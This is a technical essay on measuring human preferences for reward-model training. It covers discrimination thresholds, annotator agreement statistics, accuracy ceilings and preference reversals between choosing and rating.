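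*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes an example about someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last contains five cubes' worth. The drinker can't taste a difference of a few grains, so is indifferent between every cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last.

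A semiorder is a set of strict preferences that obeys three axioms. In the version that Suzuki takes from Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, they are:

1. Nobody prefers an option to itself.
2. If someone prefers W to X and Y to Z, they also prefer W to Z or Y to X. (The winner with the higher score must noticeably beat the other pair's loser.)
3. If someone prefers W to X and X to Y, then for any other option Z, they prefer W to Z or Z to Y. No option can be too close to call against both ends of a chain of two noticeable steps.

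Scott and Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences obey these axioms exactly when each option can have a score u such that

$$A \succ B \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(A) > u(B) + \delta$$

for a fixed positive threshold δ. Here the symbol ≻ stands for a definite preference, with no probability attached.

Suppose answers A, B and C have qualities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the threshold is 1. A and B differ by 0.6, as do B and C, so the annotator is indifferent within each pair. But A and C differ by 1.2, so the annotator prefers A to C. Indifference is therefore intransitive here. Strict preference is still transitive under any semiorder, because two differences that each exceed the threshold add up to one that also exceeds it.

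A developer who reads "about the same" as "equal quality" would give all three answers the same score, which contradicts the annotator's preference for A over C. If nobody has compared A with C, the data contain no contradiction that would reveal the mistake. If the developer treats all 400 neighboring pairs of coffee cups as equal, one cube of sugar becomes as good as five. A tie only shows that the gap between two options is no larger than the threshold, so two ties in a row allow a gap of up to twice the threshold, and ten allow up to ten times.

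The three judgments also reveal an order the annotator can't perceive directly. A is noticeably better than C but B isn't, so A must have a higher score than B. C is noticeably worse than A but B isn't, so B must have a higher score than C. A third answer to the same prompt can therefore show which of two tied answers is better. This inference requires more than one pair per prompt and annotators whose threshold stays the same from one comparison to the next.

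### Choices below the threshold

In a semiorder, a gap of 0.99 always leaves the person indifferent and a gap of 1.01 always produces a preference. The psychometric curve has no such jump. The table below shows the same three answers under both models, with the logistic curve scaled so that a gap of 1 is one JND.

| Comparison | Gap in quality | Semiorder with a threshold of 1 | Logistic curve with 75% at a gap of 1 |
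|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | Indifferent | Chooses A 66% of the time |
| B and C | 0.6 | Indifferent | Chooses B 66% of the time |
| A and C | 1.2 | Prefers A | Chooses A 79% of the time |

The models differ most in what they predict when an experimenter forces an indifferent person to choose. If differences below the threshold have no effect, the choices should split evenly. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested this on themselves in 1883 and 1884.

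Peirce and Jastrow, in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, describe a converted post-office scale that pressed on the subject's fingertip. One man operated it while the other sat behind a screen. A shuffled pack of red and black cards determined whether the operator added a small weight to a kilogram in the pan and then removed it, or began with the small weight in place, removed it and put it back. The subject had to name the order of the changes, then rate his confidence from 0 to 3. Zero meant he noticed no leaning either way, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all."

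| Subject | Added weights | Judgments with zero confidence | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 15, 30 and 60 grams | 706 of 1,125 | 62% |
| Jastrow | 15, 30 and 60 grams | 1,123 of 1,975 | 70% |
| Jastrow | 5, 10 and 20 grams | 1,560 of 1,675 | 67% |

The two men were right in 67% of the judgments that felt like pure guesses (2,257 of 3,389), which is too far above one half to be explained by chance. On the logistic curve, 67% corresponds to a margin of 0.69, a little under two thirds of a JND.

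Peirce and Jastrow's experiment is strong evidence that a person who sincerely reports no preference can have one that shows up in forced choices. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that no threshold exists and that the "false notion" of one could only confuse thought. They tested only two subjects and one sense, and the smallest difference they tested was half a percent of the load, so a threshold might exist below that. Jastrow also slipped into counting how many trials of each kind a set had contained, which may have helped him get some answers right.

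For preference data, this is an argument against a tie button, or at least for asking annotators who press it which answer they would pick if they had to. If the true probability of choosing the better answer is 62% and 101 annotators judge the pair independently, the majority will pick that answer about 99% of the time. A single forced choice is much weaker evidence, and some differences are too small to detect with any realistic number of judgments. Wang and colleagues found a mean margin of 0.0027 for the two questions about running, which is about one four-hundredth of a JND. If that figure were right, an experimenter would need about 2.2 million repeats before the lean toward one reply reached two standard errors.

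Peirce and Jastrow had another advantage over anyone who collects preferences between texts, because they knew which answer was correct. When annotators who call two replies equal still pick one of them 62% of the time, they may faintly sense that it is better, or they may have a habit of choosing the reply on the left or the one that opens with "Sure". The shuffled cards ensured that a fixed habit would be wrong as often as right. A developer can likewise offset a preference for the left by randomizing the positions of the two replies, but this doesn't remove a bias toward something in the text.

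The confidence marks are interesting in their own right. Peirce and Jastrow found that the average mark m roughly followed

$$m = c\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability of a correct answer and c is a constant for each person. The logarithm on the right is the Bradley-Terry margin. So a person's average confidence was roughly proportional to the margin, which suggests that the strength ratings Anthropic collected and then dropped may have held useful information about it.

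But the marks depended on what the subject had recently felt. When Jastrow moved from the heavier set of weights to the lighter one, his discrimination improved and his confidence fell sharply. He gave a zero in 57% of the earlier trials and 93% of the later ones. The lighter weights were harder to detect, which must account for some of the increase, but Peirce and Jastrow attributed the loss of confidence to his no longer having the 60-gram sensation in memory. An annotator who has just judged a run of lopsided pairs may likewise call the next pair a tie more readily than one who has spent the morning on close ones. This is awkward for semiorders, which require a fixed threshold, and for statistical models of ties that include one. (Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set theirs at ln 3 because they assume that equally good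 answers tie half the time, and the match with the 75% point is a coincidence.)

### Response time as a sign of difficulty

People take longer to judge differences that are hard to see. The psychologist James McKeen Cattell used this as a method of measurement in *The time of perception as a measure of differences in intensity*. A gray that reflects half the light looks closer to white than to black, and people are quicker to tell it from black than from white. Cattell proposed finding the gray that takes equally long to tell from either and calling it the midpoint for perception. Observers who picked a midpoint by eye disagreed widely.

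Response times are attractive for preference data because they can be recorded with every label without extra work for the annotator, and a long hesitation before the click suggests a close pair. According to *ResponseRank*, faster answers often indicate stronger preferences, but the signal is noisy and also varies with the annotator's speed and the complexity of the task.

Cattell's observers only had to look at two shades of gray, whereas an annotator has to read two answers before comparing them. With long answers, most of the response time goes into reading. A slow response may mean that the texts were long or the subject unfamiliar, and a very fast one may mean that the annotator didn't read to the end. Response times are therefore most informative when the answers are short or when timing starts after the annotator has finished reading. Even then, comparing one annotator's times with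 each other is safer than comparing them with someone else's.

### From weights to long answers

Weights, grays and sounds vary along physical scales, and the experimenter controls the size of the difference. The quality of an answer has no unit like the gram, so Weber's law has no direct equivalent for it. An experimenter could still build a scale for one aspect of quality. They might plant one, two, four or eight factual errors in a sound answer, ask people which of two versions is more accurate, and find the number of extra errors that people detect 75% of the time. They could then check whether that number grows with the number of errors already present, as Weber's law would predict.

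Such a study would be slow. Peirce and Jastrow got through 150 trials each in a two-hour sitting. An annotator who needs five minutes to compare two long answers would take twelve and a half hours to complete 150 comparisons, enough to estimate one just-noticeable difference. The annotator would also remember the texts, so later judgments would not be fresh. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to use many prompts, and the result would be an average over prompts of varying difficulty.

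A more basic problem is that long answers differ in several respects at once. Someone may be unable to choose between two replies that nobody could mistake for each other, such as a detailed training plan and a friendly question about the user's goals. Every difference between them is far above the threshold for noticing it, and the annotator is undecided only about how to weigh them. (A person who applies a threshold to one attribute at a time can even choose in a cycle, as Tversky showed with what he called a lexicographic semiorder.)

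The third semiorder axiom gives a way to tell this kind of indecision from a failure to notice. Savage's child, who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, still can't decide when the shopkeeper adds a bell to the bicycle, even though the child prefers it with the bell. A semiorder allows this, just as it allows B to tie with both A and C in the example above. But suppose the shopkeeper then adds a basket, the child clearly prefers the bicycle with both to the one with only a bell, and the pony still ties with all three bicycles. No single scale with a fixed threshold allows this. An experimenter could run the same test on chatbot answers by improving the friendly question twice, each time enough for the annotator to prefer the new version, and then asking the annotator to choose between the question and the plan. If the annotator still can't choose, the original tie didn't mean that the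 two replies were close in quality.

A developer also cannot identify discrimination thresholds by looking for reward-model margins of 1.10, which correspond to a 75% choice probability under the Bradley-Terry model. The 75% point in psychophysics describes one person's repeated judgments, while a 75% choice probability across a pool of annotators may mean that three quarters of them firmly prefer one answer and the rest firmly prefer the other.

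## How often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

One label gives little information about a choice probability, but second judgments of the same pairs give more. The share of second judgments that match the first measures agreement between people if they come from other annotators, and test-retest agreement if they come from the same annotators later. Researchers often report agreement between people but rarely test-retest agreement.

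Early studies report agreement as the percentage of comparisons on which two people make the same choice, which would be 50% if they chose at random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project in which labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who supplied its training data. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, which they called poor.

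### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same verdict. Some of those matches are luck, and the amount of luck depends on the number of possible verdicts and on how often annotators use each one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each annotator chose verdicts at random, but used each verdict as often as they actually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

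When annotators choose between two answers in random order, P_e is about one half and kappa is simply 2P_o − 1. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and kappa was 0.428. (This is Fleiss's version, which allows more than two annotators.)

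Annotators agree by chance less often when they can also choose "no preference". In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators from a graduate course to relabel 720 of Anthropic's pairs, two annotators per pair. The annotators preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, and had no preference 20% of the time. By chance, they would agree on 0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20², or 36%, of pairs. They agreed on 59%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.36.

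Weighted kappa also accounts for how far apart two verdicts are. If the verdicts are numbered −1 (one side), 0 (a tie) and 1 (the other side), and the penalty for a disagreement is the squared distance between them, a tie against a side has a penalty of 1 and opposite sides have a penalty of 4. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose opposite sides on 19% of pairs, and one chose a tie while the other chose a side on 22%, for an average penalty of 0.98. The average expected by chance is 1.59, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.38. The published value, computed from unrounded data, is 0.40.

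Kappa can be very low even when annotators agree on nearly everything. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 400 requests were answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, with no rejections in common. They agreed on 97.75% of the requests, but kappa is about −0.01 because two people who accept almost everything would agree about that often by chance.

Raw agreement can also overstate how well annotators agree on leaderboard data. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used graduate students as expert judges of contests between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts agreed 79.4% of the time, but one preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82.5% of contests and the other in 89.4%. Two people choosing GPT-4-Turbo at random at those rates would agree about 76% of the time. Kappa, calculated with the model names as labels, is therefore only about 0.16 (roughly, since ties may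 be counted differently in the agreement and preference rates). Both experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo overall, but they agreed little more than chance on which prompts were exceptions.

Filtering has an even larger effect on measured agreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using a six-step scale with no tie option. Weighted kappa for the raw judgments was 0.489. They then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. Keeping the most similar judgments would raise kappa even if the annotators had answered at random, so only the 0.489 measures how well the annotators agreed.

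*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports agreement above 0.8 for every subset of NVIDIA's larger successor to HelpSteer2. This is close to the filtered figure for HelpSteer2 and far above the unfiltered one. *Diverging Preferences* used unfiltered annotations and found agreement of 0.389 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and 0.268 for MultiPref.

### Why ties make rates incomparable

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports how often human judges agreed with each other about the first-turn answers. For the same judges and answers, agreement was 63% when ties counted as verdicts and 81% when ties were excluded.

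The lower chance rate with three verdicts (33% instead of 50%) accounts for only part of the gap, and the vote counts account for the rest. The 63% comes from 721 comparisons between two votes. Both judges picked a side in 479 of them, and about 388 of those matched. Both declared a tie in roughly 66 more. In about 176 of the remaining comparisons, one judge declared a tie and the other picked a side, while in only 91 did the judges pick opposite sides. Two thirds of the disagreements were therefore about whether one answer was better at all. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that almost the same share of disagreements, 63%, were of this kind among five annotators who judged 120 pairs. Leaving out ties removes all disagreements of this kind, and many of the closest pairs with them.

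Dsouza and Kovatchev's data show how much the counting rule matters:

| How to count a tie | Agreement on the same 720 pairs |
|---|---|
| As a verdict like any other | 59% |
| Half a point for a tie against a side | 70% |
| Leave out every pair with a tie | About 72% |
| As compatible with any verdict | 81% |

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) uses the half-point rule and reports 0.72 for a different set of chatbot answers. The 81% in the last row matches the 81% for MT-Bench only by coincidence, because ties are scored leniently in one figure and excluded from the other.

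### The published figures

The table below gives percentages unless a row names another statistic. Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa and works with any number of annotators.

| Source | What people compared | Who agreed with whom | Possible verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Labelers with researchers; researchers with each other; labelers with each other | Nine-point scale, indifference excluded | 77%; 73%; 72% |
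| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Answers to customers' prompts | Training contractors; a separate group of contractors | Rankings of four to nine answers in the training data | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chat replies | Researchers with crowdworkers | Eight steps, no tie | About 63% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | First-turn answers to MT-Bench | 58 judges, mostly graduate students | A, B or tie | 63% with ties; 81% without |
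| Chiang and colleagues | Answers on Arena | Visitors with experts; experts with each other | A, B, tie or both bad (on the site) | 73–83%; 79% and 90% |
| *Diverging Preferences* | HelpSteer2 answers | Three to five annotators per pair | Difference between two ratings from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| *Diverging Preferences* | MultiPref answers | Four annotators per pair | Clear or slight preference, or tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
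| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 answers | Three to five annotators per pair | Six steps, no tie | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw; 0.878 filtered |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Anthropic's chat replies | Two of 33 annotators per pair | A, B or no preference | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | General, science, code and multilingual answers | Annotators, including specialists | Graded preference | Weighted kappa above 0.8 |
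| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | Three of 16 experts per pair | A or B | 71.4%; kappa 0.428 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Answers from six models | Five annotators | A, B or tie | Alpha 0.47 |

These figures can't be used to rank the annotators by skill, because the pairs they compared differ too much. In the summarization project alone, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons (two samples from the same model) to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest comparisons (a model's summary and a reference summary). Agreement also varied by subject among the experts who compared research reports, with a kappa of 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.348 on the arts.

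Agreement between annotators depends partly on the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Two people who agree that an answer is more helpful and also more dangerous can still prefer different answers overall if they weigh helpfulness and safety differently.

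Screening annotators seems to improve agreement less than one might expect. OpenAI screened the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data, but they agreed with each other less often (72.6%) than a separate group it did not screen (77.3%). *HREF* (2024) used only annotators who got at least nine of ten easy pairs right, and their agreement on the real pairs averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across types of task. Annotators who can judge obvious differences may still disagree about close pairs. Some high agreement figures also come from small samples. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of around 80% on legal answers from a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. With only about 67 pairs, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points.

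### From agreement to choice probability

Suppose two people each pick A over B with probability p, independently of each other. Both pick A with probability p², and both pick B with probability (1 − p)². They agree at the rate

$$q = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2q-1}}{2}$$

where p is the choice probability of the more popular answer. Agreement of 63% gives p of about 0.755, and agreement of 73% gives about 0.84. An agreement rate thus makes annotators look less reliable than they are, because it combines the noise of two people. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other people to choose between the versions. They chose the edited version 84.1% of the time. If every edit was equally easy to notice, two of these people would have agreed only 73% of the time.

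The formula applies to choices without ties, and p is a probability across people, so it reflects firm disagreement as well as wavering.

The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard, which isn't true of any real dataset. At the other extreme, a dataset might contain only pairs on which everyone agrees and pairs on which everyone chooses at random with equal odds. Two annotators would agree on half of the random pairs, so 73% agreement would mean that 54% of the pairs are random and everyone agrees on the other 46%. An average choice probability of 0.84 would describe neither kind of pair.

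Stiennon and colleagues found that single labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, while the most common verdict of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If every pair had the same choice probability, a vote of three would raise agreement from 72% to about 78%. If labelers always agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, agreement would stay at 72%, because the majority of three random choices is still random. The observed 77% suggests that labelers leaned consistently one way on many of the pairs they disagreed about. The evidence is modest because the 77% comes only from the subset of pairs with enough labels.

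With four labels per pair, developers could check directly whether all pairs are equally hard or whether annotators are certain about some and choose at random on the rest. Two or three labels aren't enough, because the agreement rate alone then determines the share of unanimous verdicts. If two annotators agree 73% of the time, four labels would split two-two on 11% of pairs in the first case and 20% in the second. MultiPref has four labels per pair, two from experts and two from crowdworkers, but *ResponseRank* counts 26% of these labels as ties (after a filter on length), which complicates the calculation.

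### The highest accuracy a reward model can reach

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it gives the higher score to the answer that an annotator chose. Even a perfect model can't score 100% on this test if annotators waver or disagree. The best it can do is to pick the more popular answer every time, which matches a randomly selected annotator with probability p. Many papers use the agreement rate q as the limit instead, but p is higher:

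$$p - q = (1-p)(2p-1) \ge 0 \quad\text{for } p \ge \tfrac12$$

The agreement rate and the accuracy ceiling are equal only for pairs on which annotators always agree or split evenly. Over a whole dataset, the ceiling therefore lies between the agreement rate and the value of p that the formula gives if all pairs are assumed to be equally hard.

| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling if pairs are certain or coin tosses | Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard |
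|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% |

A reward model whose accuracy equals the rate at which annotators agree with each other predicts an annotator's choice as well as another annotator would. A model can exceed this rate because the other annotator's choice contains noise that the model's prediction can avoid.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had trained them 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the labelers' agreement rate of 72.6%. For labelers outside the training group, accuracy was 69.6%. The models may still have had more to learn, because the ceiling on their accuracy could have been as high as 84%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound and attributes most of the remaining errors of its own model,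 which is 65.68% accurate, to ambiguous pairs. But the ceiling for predicting one expert's choice lies between 71.4% and 83%, and for predicting the majority of three experts it could reach 92%, so much of the remaining error may well come from the model itself.

All these ceilings apply to a model that has no information about who is judging. If beginners and experienced runners want different replies, a model that is given the user's experience level can exceed the ceilings.

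### Asking the same person again

Having the same person judge a pair twice can distinguish wavering from firm disagreement. The most direct figures come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Participants supplied their own ChatGPT queries and personal details, then compared an answer that used those details with one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

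| First judgment | Same side three days later | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

By the same formula, a 68% rate of choosing the same side when one person repeats a comparison corresponds to a choice probability of 0.80. This is low for people judging answers to their own questions, especially since the researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences. Consistency would probably be lower on ordinary pairs. However, a move to "about the same" counted as a failure to choose the same side, so some of the 24 failures may not be reversals.

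The gap between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction, but the sample is small, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six if strength made no difference. The intervals also treat the 75 judgments as independent, although they come from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is greater. The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" judgments for their reward model, and they describe its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. By the argument above, the ceiling could be anywhere from 73.9% to about 85%, and the 46 repeats behind the retest rate are too few to estimate either bound precisely.

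Larger repeat studies of preference pairs are hard to find. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely rates the same output twice in widely used RLHF datasets. PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, has some repeats, but they are of scores, not choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators judged the same answers on two occasions, once as pairs and once with separate ratings. Each annotator's two verdicts matched 60% of the time, hardly more than the 59% agreement between different people who compared the pairs. Because the question changed, the 60% figure reflects both annotators' inconsistency and the effect of the format.

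A proper retest would need only about 930 independent repeats to estimate an agreement rate near 68% to within three percentage points. A developer who buys 50,000 comparisons could get these repeats by showing 2% of the pairs twice.

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, points out that repeating items takes time and money and that tired annotators relax their standards. He proposes a check within a single session, in which an annotator compares all three pairs of three items and the verdicts are tested for transitivity. An annotator who chose at random among A, B and a tie would pass 13 times in 27, or 48% of the time. Without a tie option, random choices would pass 75% of the time, so Amidei considers the check unsuitable for forced choices.

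This check penalizes annotators who have a discrimination threshold, because it counts intransitive indifference as inconsistent, although Luce's semiorders allow it. Six of the 14 failing patterns are of this kind. If they counted as consistent, random answers would pass 70% of the time, and the check would be much less able to detect them.

### How many judgments one pair needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a particular pair is a true coin toss or has a choice probability of 0.6. The usual standard for such a test allows a 5% chance of finding a lean that isn't there and demands an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of independent judgments required is

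$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

The number of judgments needed falls to 29 for a choice probability of 0.75 and rises to 783 for 0.55. Chiang and colleagues' experts took three to five minutes per comparison, so 194 judgments of one pair would take 10 to 16 hours. As with threshold measurements, one annotator would remember the texts, and dividing the judgments among 194 people would measure the choice probability across people instead of one person's.

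Estimates for single pairs must therefore use labels from similar pairs. A reward model does this implicitly when it gives similar scores to similar answers. A developer can also do it explicitly, by grouping pairs with similar reward margins and counting how often annotators choose the higher-scoring answer in each group. With 194 pairs in a group and one label per pair, the developer can distinguish an average rate of 0.6 from 0.5.

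If annotators choose the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time across a group of pairs, every pair may have a choice probability of 0.6, or annotators may always choose that answer in 60% of the pairs and never in the rest. A second judgment of each pair distinguishes these cases, because the two judgments would match 52% of the time in the first case and 100% of the time in the second. Two judgments on each of many pairs are therefore more useful for studying uncertainty than hundreds on one. If some second judgments come from the same annotator and others from a different one, the developer can also estimate how much of the variation is within annotators and how much is between them.

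## Preference reversals between choosing and rating

An annotator can choose the better of two answers or score each answer alone. If both tasks measured the same preference, the answer with the higher score would also be the one chosen, apart from random errors. Experiments with gambles in 1971 showed that people can choose one option and then put a higher value on the other, which psychologists call a preference reversal. These reversals happened far too regularly for random errors to explain them.

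### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets of nearly equal average value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each.

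Someone who attaches a single value to each bet should put the higher price on the bet they chose. Many participants put the higher price on the bet they rejected, and most of these reversals went in the same direction.

| Experiment | Price that participants named | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet | Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
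| 173 students, imaginary bets | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real payoffs | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether random error alone could produce these results. Suppose the safe bet is truly preferred with probability p, and people misreport their preference at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of judgments in which the safe bet and the long shot, respectively, come out ahead in both tasks. Let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then

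$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The left side can never exceed 0.25, but the data give values between 0.27 and 0.32 in the three experiments. The closest case, p = 0.5, would also require both kinds of reversal to be equally common, but they clearly weren't.

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later priced the long shot higher and 3.06 if their prices agreed with their choice. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safe bet all three times he saw the pair, then priced it at 400 points three times and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His price for the long shot varied, but it was always higher than his price for the bet he had consistently chosen.

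In Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation, people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, so the long shot's large prize inflates its price. They have no such starting point when choosing between bets. In the second experiment, people's prices were related to the relative size of the prizes but not to the difference in possible losses, and the reverse was true of their choices. One participant said his assessment of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

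The experimenter pointed out the contradiction to 11 participants. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after they were shown how someone could exploit their prices to take their points repeatedly, and two refused to change anything. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

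### A cycle or an effect of the question

*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, reports experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." Grether and Plott suspected that reversals came from weak incentives, hidden indifference, or a habit of asking for more than a thing is worth when selling it. They therefore paid some participants according to the outcomes, let people say that they didn't care which bet they played, and in one experiment asked for a bet's cash equivalent without mentioning selling. Reversals persisted, and among people who chose the safe bet, the reversal rate was 56% without real stakes and 70% with them.

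That left open what a reversal is. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at 4 dollars and the long shot at 6. If the prices are accurate, this person would take the long shot over 5 dollars in cash, and 5 dollars over the safe bet. Together with the original choice, that makes a cycle. But the prices may be wrong. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two possibilities in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, published in 1990, by asking people to choose between each bet and a preset sum of cash. For reversals in which the sum lay between the two prices, they found:

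| Long shot or cash? | Safe bet or cash? | Interpretation | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Cash | The choices form a cycle | 10.0% |
| Cash | Cash | The long shot's price was too high | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Safe bet | The safe bet's price was too low | 6.1% |
| Cash | Safe bet | Both prices were wrong | 18.4% |

In 90% of cases, the choices fitted a single order and the prices disagreed with it. Random choices would have put about a quarter of the cases in each row. Some of the other 10% may be mistakes rather than real cycles, since one careless choice can produce what looks like a cycle.

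Developers who train on such judgments need to know why a choice and a rating conflict. If the conflict is noise, more labels will average it out, and one score per answer remains a fair summary. If the choices form a cycle, no set of scores can reproduce them. If the conflict comes from how the question is asked, choices and ratings can each yield a consistent set of scores, but the two sets will differ however many labels the developer collects. The developer then has to decide whether choices or ratings come closer to what users want.

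A developer could run a similar test on model answers. If an annotator chooses answer A over B but scores A at 4 and B at 6, the developer can find a third answer that the annotator scored at 5 and ask for a choice between it and each of the others. This would reveal any cycle in the choices. It would be less informative about which score was wrong, because the third answer's score may also be distorted, whereas the value of five dollars in cash is known exactly.

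The gambling experiments also compared choosing with pricing, which is different from scoring an answer from 1 to 7. Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the probabilities, as choices did, while prices depended on the payoffs. An answer has no prize that an annotator might start from. The experiments therefore don't show whether choices and ratings of answers conflict systematically.

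### Ratings and choices of model answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of rating and choosing. One group of 13 crowdworkers scored answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B, one at a time on a scale of 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw the same answers in 500 pairs, and for each pair chose one answer or called them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments under each method and counted the answer with the higher score as the winner by ratings. Ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs.

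| | Choices: equal | Choices: answer 1 | Choices: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: answer 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: answer 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties: on 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs, but that is a third of the 41.5% on which both gave a winner. Unrelated verdicts would have conflicted on half of those. Some of the ties may come from the scale, because about 80% of scores were above 4 and two answers of somewhat different quality could easily get the same number.

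It isn't clear how much of this disagreement comes from the method. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority of three other people's choices, giving half a point when only one side called a pair equal. Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, ratings and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the method appears to cause no more disagreement than changing the person. The comparison is slightly unfair, because one person's verdict is noisier than the combined verdict of three, and combined verdicts should agree more often if the method makes no difference. The method therefore plausibly has an effect, but its size is unknown. Different people did the two tasks, so the table also can't show that any individual reversed a preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people use both methods, but didn't ask either question twice.

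A cleaner test would ask each annotator both questions twice. Choices might match repeated choices 80% of the time, and ratings might match repeated ratings equally often. If noise were the only cause of disagreement, choices would then match ratings about 80% of the time too. A match rate of only 65% would mean that, for many pairs, the preferred response depended on which question was asked.

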